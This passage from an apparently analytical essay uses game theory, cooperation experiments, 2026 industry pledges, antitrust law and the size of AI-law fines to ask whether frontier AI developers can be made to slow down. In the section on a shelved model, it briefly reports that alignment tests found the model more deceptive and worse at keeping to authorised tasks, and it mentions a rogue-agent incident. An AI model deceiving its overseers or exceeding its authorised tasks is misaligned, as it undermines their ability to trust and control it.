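| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Purely selfish players would never pay to punish in the last round and, reasoning backward, would not do so earlier either. The threat of punishment would then not be credible, and contributions would stay at zero. The students did punish, however, which Fehr and Gächter attribute to anger at free riders. In the last round in fixed groups, 82.5 per cent of students contributed everything when they could punish, while 53 per cent contributed nothing when they could not.

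The punishments were large enough to meet the deterrence condition. In fixed groups, students who gave at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others received about 6.8 punishment points, which cut their earnings by 68 per cent. At that rate, someone who kept everything while the other three gave everything would fall from 44 tokens to about 14, compared with 32 for contributing. The expected penalty of about 30 tokens exceeded the 12-token gain from defection.

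Han and colleagues' models also depend on developers being willing to accept a loss to punish careless rivals. But the students could see exactly what each person had given and respond within minutes. A developer normally can't see how much safety work a rival has skipped, and it has few lawful ways to take away two-thirds of that rival's earnings.

*The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) reports an experiment in which mild legal sanctions partly replaced punishment by other players, but compliance still rose and enforcement cost less overall. A weak law could therefore help even if it made companies less inclined to police one another.

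### Fines too small to deter

Tyran and Feld tested sanctions that resemble law more closely. In their working paper *Why People Obey the Law* (2002), 102 students took part in an experiment in groups of three. Each student had 20 points, and each point given to the group paid every member 0.5 points. A student therefore earned 10 points more by keeping everything than by giving everything, whatever the others did. The law required students to give everything and automatically fined anyone who gave less.

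A fine of 4 points was too small to deter a selfish player, but a fine of 14 was large enough. Some students played under a law that the experimenters imposed. Others first decided by majority vote whether to have one. They played each version once and learned no results until the end. The payoffs in the table assume that the other two members both give everything or both give nothing.

| Fine | T | R | P | S | Share given, law imposed | Share given, law accepted by vote |
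|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30% | – |
| 4 points | 36 | 30 | 16 | 10 | 38% | 64% |
| 14 points | 26 | 30 | 6 | 10 | 93% | 96% |

When the experimenters imposed the law, the results roughly matched Becker's theory. The larger fine nearly eliminated free riding, while the smaller one had no statistically significant effect. The smaller fine worked much better when a group had voted for it. Groups that rejected it gave only 22 per cent, and those that rejected the larger fine gave 15 per cent.

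How much students gave depended much more on whether the small fine passed than on how they had voted, so the higher giving under the fine was not just a result of generous people voting for it. Tyran and Feld could check this because they asked each student in advance what they would give under every possible result of the vote. Students who voted for the fine gave 62 per cent if it passed and 17 per cent if it failed. Those who voted against it gave 68 and 23 per cent.

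The vote changed what students expected of each other. Students expected the other two members to give about 25 per cent of their points if neither supported the small fine, and about 95 per cent if both did. Students who expected more from the others also gave more themselves.

Money alone can't explain this, because a fine of 4 points leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. Many of the students evidently cared about more than money and preferred to cooperate as long as others did. For them it was an assurance game, and the vote assured them that others would cooperate. If the people running AI companies have similar preferences, a law that all the companies had openly supported could achieve more than we would expect from its fines alone.

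The published version, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006), reaches the same conclusions. But the advantage of a vote over an imposed law was only just statistically significant in the working paper (p = 0.044), and it does not seem to hold everywhere. In *Cooperation and authoritarian values*, Vollan, Landmann and colleagues (2017) compared chosen and imposed rules among students and workers in China and found the most cooperation under the imposed rule. They link this to the participants' attitudes to authority. A vote may build trust only among people who see voting as the proper way to make rules.

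Voters may also choose a sanction that deters, as 70 per cent of Tyran and Feld's students did when the larger fine was available. In *State or Nature?* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2014), groups designed their own systems of formal sanctions, which proved popular and efficient when they cost nothing to set up. That condition matters because real inspectors are expensive.

A small fine can even make behaviour worse. The best-known case is an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000 as *A Fine Is a Price*. They followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six centres charged parents a fine of 10 shekels (a few dollars at the time) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four had no fine.

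Late collections at the six centres roughly doubled over the following weeks, while those at the other four barely changed. In the seventeenth week the researchers ended the fine, but parents kept arriving late as often as they had while it was in force.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. The fine may have made parents see the extra time as a service they could buy, so they no longer felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting. Or parents may not have known how the centre would react to lateness, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Either change would be hard to reverse, which could explain why ending the fine did not help.

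The second explanation seems more relevant to AI developers, because a company can worry about what a government might do without feeling guilty. Once a law sets a low maximum fine, the company knows the worst that can happen. The day-care result may not generalise to other small fines, though, because the parents had been holding back voluntarily and the fine could undermine that restraint. In Tyran and Feld's experiment, the students were strangers with no such restraint to undermine, and the small imposed fine did no measurable harm. The day-care centres never tried a large fine, so the study isn't evidence against one.

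### From students to companies

These experiments are better evidence of an effect's direction than of how large it would be in an industry. Students earned about $16 each in Tyran and Feld's experiment and about $34 in Fehr and Gächter's. People might calculate more carefully with larger sums at stake, and a fine smaller than the gain from defection would then deter them much less than it deterred students who had voted for it.

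Companies also have employees whose job is to do that calculation. A student who feels bound by a vote can obey, while an executive with the same feeling may have to explain to a board why the company is giving up revenue to avoid a fine it could easily afford. Lawyers could push the other way by advising against any breach, however small the fine, because it might lead to lawsuits or lost contracts. An experiment without boards or lawyers can't show which influence is stronger.

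Students are also not typical of the people who make such decisions. Dickinson, Masclet and Villeval (2014), in *Norm Enforcement in Social Dilemmas*, had newly appointed police commissioners play similar games and found that they cooperated significantly more than students. The commissioners also spent more on punishing others when the experimenters imposed the sanctions. Founders of AI companies may differ from students just as much, though perhaps in the opposite direction, since they have chosen to enter a race.

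Competition would also select among developers and their leaders. A student who contributed while others kept everything earned less in that round but still played in the next one. A developer that holds back while its rivals race may lose its investors, or its board may replace the chief executive with someone less patient. The people left in charge could then be less willing to cooperate than the original leaders, even if no individual had become less cooperative.

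Enforcement was also far easier in the laboratory. Tyran and Feld could compute exactly who had broken the law, and they fined every offender. If an authority had caught only one offender in four, the expected penalty from the 14-point fine would have been 3.5 points, less than the small fine that failed to deter students when the experimenters imposed it. At that detection rate, the fine would have had to exceed 40 points to outweigh the 10 points that a student gained by keeping everything. The students also could not appeal, move to another country or lobby for a weaker rule.

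## What AI developers did when restraint was voluntary

Frontier developers have the boards, lawyers and investors that the laboratory games left out, and since 2025 several of them have had to decide in public whether to hold back. Their decisions are evidence about their payoffs only if a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would have decided differently from one in an assurance game, and often it wouldn't have. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, asked all AI companies to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no company could be confident the others would follow. Such doubts are enough to keep a developer in an assurance game from pausing, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would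 have ignored the letter even without them.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each one requires. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax those requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

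OpenAI's clause is close to the best reply in an assurance game, which is to hold back for as long as the rival does. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a developer would have no use for such a clause, because it would skip the safeguards whatever its rival did. In a repeated dilemma, the clause could serve as a threat, since a rival that cuts corners gains less if OpenAI then cuts some too. A company that only wanted an excuse could have written the same clause, because OpenAI itself judges whether the condition holds. The clause is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI prefers mutual restraint (R) to racing alone (T). That preference would be properly tested if every rival kept its safeguards and OpenAI still had a commercial reason to drop its own.

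If every developer adopted a clause like this, one careless company could lead all the others to loosen their safeguards, much as the students in the number game lowered their choices towards the lowest in the group. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival limits how far its safeguards would drop, but the least careful developer would still roughly determine the final level.

OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI also depended on a rival's conduct. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI never defined such a project or what "close" meant. It said only that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Rivals couldn't tell whether OpenAI had broken the promise, so they could hardly rely on it.

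Anthropic went further than OpenAI by committing in its safety policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In June, according to Felstead, the company's Anthropic Institute similarly wrote that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

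Anthropic was in effect saying that racing along with its rivals (P) was better than holding back alone (S). Both games assume this, so the retreat fits either game. But it suggests that Anthropic did not think it was in the most hopeful case that Fudenberg and Koh describe, where the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down briefly whatever its rival does.

The two games differ more in what a developer should do next. In a prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic would not want to pause even if its rivals did. In an assurance game, it would look for a way to make joint restraint credible. In the June essay, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or temporarily halt its own work if its leading competitors "also did so in a verifiable manner". This is very nearly a statement that R is greater than T, and the most direct one any of these companies has made.

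The demand for verification makes the offer more believable, because inspectors would catch Anthropic cheating as readily as anyone else. A developer that planned to race in secret would prefer a pause based on trust. But "expect" is not a commitment, and Anthropic may never have to act on it, because its conditions include several well-resourced developers in several countries stopping on the same terms and being able to check one another. In the RAND example with a catastrophe cost of 25, a developer needs to be 64 per cent sure that a single rival will hold back. If it has four rivals that decide independently, and one racer can ruin the pause, each rival must be about 89 per cent likely to hold back.

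### A model held back

Conditional promises require no sacrifice until they are tested, but in 2026 OpenAI gave up a planned release. In August it said that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). On 28 September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problems reportedly included more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

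The model failed OpenAI's own standard, and OpenAI held it back. Neither game, in its simplest form, predicts this. In a prisoner's dilemma, the company would have released the model anyway. In an assurance game, it would have done so unless it expected its rivals to hold back too, and none of them had agreed to delay anything. For this model, at least, OpenAI seems to have preferred holding back alone to releasing along with everyone else, which means that S was above P.

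Customers may be the simplest explanation. Businesses that let AI agents work inside their systems have little use for an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so a faulty release might have earned less than a late one. Legal and political risks also favored delay. Berkowitz mentions a recent rogue-agent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which Amodei thought could have been far worse. A second incident would have brought more lawsuits and demands for regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly endorsed a slower pace two weeks earlier, so releasing a model that had failed the company's own tests would have made him look insincere.

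Shelving the release probably cost OpenAI little, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for a new model. People outside the company don't know how much revenue that month would have brought in. A developer that shelves a release can still use the model internally and train the next one, so OpenAI may have given up some sales without slowing its research. Most theoretical models of the AI race are about slowing research. The August decision concerned development itself and is closer to the restraint in those models, but the stated reason was again a risk in the product, not an understanding with rivals.

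A developer may voluntarily delay a model that would embarrass it within weeks. It has much less reason to delay one that works well and pleases customers, even if releasing it gives the world less time to prepare for the next model.

### Calls to slow down together

The 2026 appeals were about delaying a good model for the sake of the overall pace. The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has signatures from 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked for an international effort to develop pacing tools, not for a pause, and none of them promised to slow down.

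Some signatories added comments in a personal capacity that suggest different games. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, which is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. Shantanu Jain, also of OpenAI, wrote that pushing ahead is by default in the interest of individual companies and countries, which sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" of a possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Common knowledge changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but it can matter a great deal in an assurance game, where a developer may race only because it fears that its rival will race out of fear.

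But employees do not set their company's pace. Meta's chief scientist signed around the time its chief executive was criticising tight control of AI.

On September 12, Amodei wrote in an essay that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported him (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis thought the details needed work but the direction was correct.

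The appeal would make sense in a prisoner's dilemma as well as in an assurance game, so the four rivals' endorsements don't show which of these games they were in. At most, the endorsements count against a deadlock.

The endorsements may not even do that, because they were largely cheap talk, meaning statements that bind nobody and don't directly affect the speaker's payoff. In the RAND example with a catastrophe cost of 25, a developer that races gets 51 if its rival holds back and 35 if its rival races too. Even a developer that intends to race therefore gains 16 by persuading its rival to slow down. The gain is also 16 when the catastrophe cost is 10 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Since a developer benefits from calling for restraint whatever it plans to do, rivals should learn little from the call.

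Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow frontier development without waiting for the government. Sacks said that a refusal would expose "another bid for regulatory capture", or else an election-season stunt. But a refusal would not prove insincerity, because a sincere developer in an assurance game would also refuse to slow down if it doubted its rivals. If the two companies had slowed down together, that would have been real evidence of an assurance game, but Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would still have been free to race.

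Other critics thought the proposal served Anthropic's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for the race to slow down. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted by Berkowitz, said Amodei was making a case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic.

A small change to the RAND example shows how a leader could want a common rule without fearing disaster. Suppose first place is still worth 100 and second place 20, but one developer is ahead. It has a 70 per cent chance of arriving first if both keep a steady pace, but only 55 per cent if both race, because racing leaves more to luck. If we leave out any loss from catastrophe, mutual restraint is worth 76 to the leader and 44 to the follower, while mutual racing is worth 64 to the leader and 56 to the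 follower. Self-interest alone would therefore make the leader ask for a slowdown and the follower oppose it.

If Karpf is right that Anthropic was beating OpenAI, this explanation fits Altman's support less well than Amodei's. It could still apply to Altman, because all four companies are established compared with smaller developers and the makers of open models, who might find safety rules harder to afford. Musk had a further interest, since Anthropic is a major customer for his data-centre capacity.

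The threat of a harsher law could also have produced these statements. Members of Congress were pressing to act on AI before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. A company that expects a law has reason to ask for a mild one in any of these games.

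Amodei's change of mind fits more than one of these accounts. Early in 2026 he still thought slowing the technology substantially was untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could enforce an agreement. In September he said he had changed his mind partly because AI had begun to advance much faster. In the RAND model, a developer that comes to see a greater danger can move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. But Anthropic was also in the lead by then, which would have changed its interests in the same direction. Amodei still wanted any slowdown to last no longer than American companies' lead over Chinese ones.

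Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than endorsements. Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-level access, and Altman said OpenAI would offer access too. A company that planned to break its safety promises would have less reason to admit people who could report it. But these evaluators check safety procedures and incidents, so a developer could satisfy them and still race. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That could be an expensive form of restraint, but a company may have several reasons to postpone selling its shares. By November, Amodei was asking for more than voluntary measures, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation.

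### The White House Accord

The first agreement after the September appeals set no limit on the pace of AI development. On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is his term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

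The companies agreed to four layers of protection: technical controls on their models, an internal team to monitor safety, an independent external auditor, and oversight by the board. The accord originally gave no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

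| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

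The dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments remain voluntary and carry no penalty, so T and P have barely changed. A company that breaks its word risks its reputation and the administration's goodwill. It may also risk a stricter law, since the accord leaves room for later federal legislation, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. If the companies take that possibility seriously, they face a small expected penalty of unknown size.

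The accord could build some trust, because in an assurance game, a developer that sees its rivals hiring credible auditors has less reason to skimp on its own safety work. But each company hires its own auditor and adopts its own internal standards, so the audits may be hard to compare. Askell and colleagues credited the success of the nuclear industry's scheme to a regulator that could impose meaningful sanctions. The task force can ask for dates, but the accord gives it no power to impose such sanctions.

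The audits don't give anyone assurance about speed either. A developer could meet every commitment in the table and still race as fast as its computing power allowed, which is why Gan concludes that the accord does not slow the race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Developers in either game could sign such a document without giving up much, so we can infer almost nothing from their signatures about how T compares with R.

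### Why competitors cannot simply agree to pause

Seventeen days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four companies whose leaders had endorsed the idea signed an agreement that didn't limit speed. An agreement on speed might have been illegal, so the omission doesn't necessarily show that the leaders were insincere, or even that they faced a prisoner's dilemma.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are usually in this group, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

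Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, which a friendly federal government could not stop.

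The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies its competitors, which then pause work on similar models until the developers have dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions:

- If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
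- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, they risk a finding that it is illegal per se.

Commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating would all make a pause more likely to last, because they increase each developer's trust in the others or reduce what it would gain by racing alone. But they also increase the legal risk, because a plaintiff would use them to prove that an agreement existed. Felstead explains that even OpenAI's 2018 promise has this problem. The company could lawfully stop competing on its own, but it also promised to assist the other project, which would presumably have to consent.

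Antitrust law therefore makes the companies' failure to agree on a pace weaker evidence of which game they are playing. Developers in an assurance game could all want a pause, trust one another reasonably well, and still not sign an agreement because their lawyers advised against it. Until the law is clearer, their inaction can't show whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

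Felstead proposes several ways to make the law clearer. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason and limits the damages they might have to pay. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, but an amendment could allow temporary restrictions tied to specific dangers and open to review. Congress could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for AI would make it safer to share test results and incident reports, but it would not cover agreements to stop.

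The government could do some of this without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, and have since opened a public inquiry into new ones. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented from the FTC's decision to withdraw them, is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a "business review" of a specific plan, in which the department explains how it would apply antitrust law to that plan. Neither guidelines nor a favourable review would bind the state attorneys general.

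Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. Companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Felstead also considers this the least likely solution in the near term.

These routes suit different games. Permission to coordinate could be enough in an assurance game, where developers mainly need to reassure one another. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would also have to write penalties into their agreement, and a developer that expected to profit from racing could decline to sign. A statute would bind that developer too, if the penalty for ignoring it were large enough.

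## Penalties in AI laws compared with frontier revenue

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that mainly require frontier developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they have written and report serious incidents. None of these laws limits how fast they may develop AI. In the three states, the largest fine for a single violation equals about 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. In the EU, it equals about eleven days' revenue for a company whose sales are steady.

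### The maximum fines

California's SB 53, the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2025). A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks, fails to report a critical safety incident, or doesn't follow its own safety framework. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the reduction among several concessions to the bill's opponents.

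New York also reduced the fines in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with amendments that lowered those maximums to $1 million and $3 million (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Illinois adopted the same two figures in SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

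California's legislature had earlier passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the bill would have set fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is more. The fixed sum sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

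Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). That is about $185 million a day. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026), or about $137 million a day. The table shows how long each company takes to bring in revenue equal to the maximum fine.

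| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | 8, then 23 minutes | 10.5, then 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days, if revenue is steady | 11 days, if revenue is steady |
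| SB 53, earlier draft | $10 million | 1.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | $10 million, then $30 million | 1.3, then 3.9 hours | 1.8, then 5.3 hours |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), for a model trained with $1 billion of computing power | $100 million, then $300 million | 13, then 39 hours | 18, then 53 hours |

Even the rejected American fines were small compared with frontier revenue. The maximum fine under SB 1047 would have risen with the cost of training a model, but not with the revenue the model later earned. A developer could have budgeted for a possible fine of 10 per cent of its training costs.

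SB 53's penalty clause applies only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that trains an equally powerful model but has less revenue must still publish a transparency report, but it faces no fine under that clause if it fails to. New York uses the same revenue threshold as California. This matters for a race because a well-funded start-up with little revenue may be the competitor most inclined to hurry.

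The chance of a sanction depends heavily on one office in each state. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois acts expressly rule out private lawsuits, and that only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under California's. If the office responsible is busy with other cases or doesn't want to sue a large local employer, the expected penalty may be close to zero whatever the statutory maximum.

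### Last year's revenue

A turnover-based fine grows with the company, but it lags by a year because it is calculated on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier. For a company growing at that rate, a fine of 3 per cent of last year's revenue is about 0.25 per cent of this year's.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. At that rate for the full year, its 2025 turnover would have been $5.6 billion and the maximum fine in 2026 would be $168 million, equal to about 22 hours of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

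The lag can also raise the maximum fine. In EU competition law, the "preceding" year is the one before the Commission's decision, and the AI Act presumably works the same way. If the Commission took two years to reach a decision, a fast-growing developer's turnover could be far higher in the year before the decision than in the year of the breach. If it had grown twelvefold between those two years, the maximum of 3 per cent would equal 36 per cent of the company's turnover in the year of the breach.

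The filing's growth figures imply that Anthropic earned roughly $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A decision in 2027 could therefore bring a fine of at least $1 billion, about six times the estimated maximum for 2026. A company that expects to keep growing should account for the larger fine, though it may also expect to be better able to pay it.

The result also depends on what counts as turnover. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that an earlier figure of $70 billion had included partners' sales in full, which is how Anthropic counts them. A fine of three per cent would be $1.5 billion on the lower figure of $50 billion and $2.1 billion on the higher one. The choice matters more for a company with large businesses outside AI. If a group earns $400 billion a year, including $10 billion from AI, the maximum fine would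 be $300 million based on the AI subsidiary's turnover but $12 billion based on the whole group's, which is more than the AI business earns in a year.

### When a $2 billion fine is too small

Suppose that skipping a safeguard would bring a developer an extra $1.7 billion, a tenth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and that the maximum fine is $2 billion, roughly 3 per cent of that quarter's revenue multiplied by four. The fine exceeds the gain, so breaking the rule looks like a mistake.

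If the chance of a sanction is 50 per cent, however, the expected penalty is $1 billion and the developer comes out $700 million ahead on average. At 90 per cent, the expected penalty rises to $1.8 billion and the developer loses $100 million on average. The developer breaks even at 85 per cent. If a regulator had only a 50 per cent chance of imposing a sanction, it would need a fine of more than $3.4 billion, or 5 per cent of annual revenue, to make the violation unprofitable on average, but the EU caps fines at 3 per cent.

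The margin at 90 per cent is small. If the developer paid the penalty two years later and discounted future money at 10 per cent a year, the expected penalty would be worth about $1.5 billion at the time of the decision, and the violation would be profitable again. With a maximum penalty of $168 million, the violation would be profitable even if punishment were immediate and certain.

The example treats the whole $1.7 billion as gain, but revenue is not profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. If half of the extra revenue went on computing power and other costs, the gain would be $850 million, and a 50 per cent chance of a $2 billion fine would deter the violation. But a company raising money may value revenue far above the profit it brings. If investors value a developer at ten times its annual revenue, an extra $1.7 billion that recurs every year adds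 $17 billion to its valuation.

### The cost of obeying

Comparing a fine with a company's revenue can make the fine look weaker than it is. A fine deters a violation if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from that violation, which may be tiny even for a company with enormous sales. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls $1 million per violation a high ceiling that is likely to encourage companies to comply in advance.

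A fine of $1 million is probably enough to deter developers from ignoring the duty to publish a safety framework. Several developers had written such documents before any law required them, and writing another might cost a few hundred thousand dollars in staff time. The fine is larger than that saving, and a developer that didn't publish would almost certainly be caught, because anyone can check whether the framework is on the company's website.

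New York's act contains an even smaller penalty that may still be large enough to make developers comply. A large developer must file a statement with its address, owners and contacts, and the state can charge $1,000 for each day that the statement is missing or false. Although Anthropic earns $1,000 in about half a second, the form costs almost nothing to complete, the state publishes a list of the companies that have filed, and a year of refusal would cost $365,000.

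Reporting a safety incident is more expensive because the news could drive customers away. If a report would cost a developer $20 million in lost contracts, a $1 million fine would not persuade it to report, even if it were sure to be caught. California's law instead lowers the cost of reporting. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state's annual summary gives only anonymised totals. The law also makes concealment riskier by protecting employees responsible for handling safety risks if they disclose a violation.

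Independent audits are another borderline case. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, a requirement that was dropped from SB 53. If a thorough audit costs more than $3 million, skipping it will save a developer more than the largest fine for a repeated violation. A company could avoid the fine by buying a cheap audit, but that audit might find very little.

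The most expensive duty in SB 53 is to follow one's own framework, because a framework may require a delay. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 25 per cent, and half of the extra revenue would be profit, each day of delay costs the company about $23 million. If the chance of a sanction is 50 per cent, the longest delay that each fine could enforce is as follows.

| Fine | Expected penalty | Longest delay |
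|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53) | $500,000 | 31 minutes |
| $3 million (RAISE Act, later violations) | $1.5 million | 1.6 hours |
| $168 million (3% of estimated 2025 revenue) | $84 million | 3.6 days |
| $2.04 billion (3% of revenue at the third-quarter rate) | $1.02 billion | 44 days |

These figures use invented margins and omit the value of staying ahead of rivals, which would make every delay harder to enforce. They also omit lawsuits and reputational damage, which would make delays easier to enforce. Still, plausible changes to the assumptions would not close the gap between half an hour and 44 days. A state fine can make a developer publish its promises, but it is too small to give the developer a sufficient financial reason to keep an expensive one.

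SB 53 lets a developer lawfully avoid an expensive promise by changing its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that wants to release a model sooner can therefore weaken a requirement in its framework instead of breaking it. Raising the fine for breaking a framework would also give developers more reason to write vague ones, unless a public authority set a minimum standard for their contents.

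New York's original bill would have been much harder to comply with. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it prohibited developers from deploying any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A ban like that could have forced a long delay, but on the table's assumptions, even a $30 million fine would have matched the revenue lost in only about 16 hours of delay. The amended act's duties are nearly identical to California's, so New York reduced both the fine and the cost of complying. Cutting the maximum fine tenfold probably mattered less than dropping the ban, which a court could have enforced by ordering the company to stop.

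The amended act still allows the Attorney General to seek injunctions. These court orders could force a company to publish a missing document or follow the framework it has adopted, but they could not require a delay that the framework doesn't contain.

### What counts as one violation

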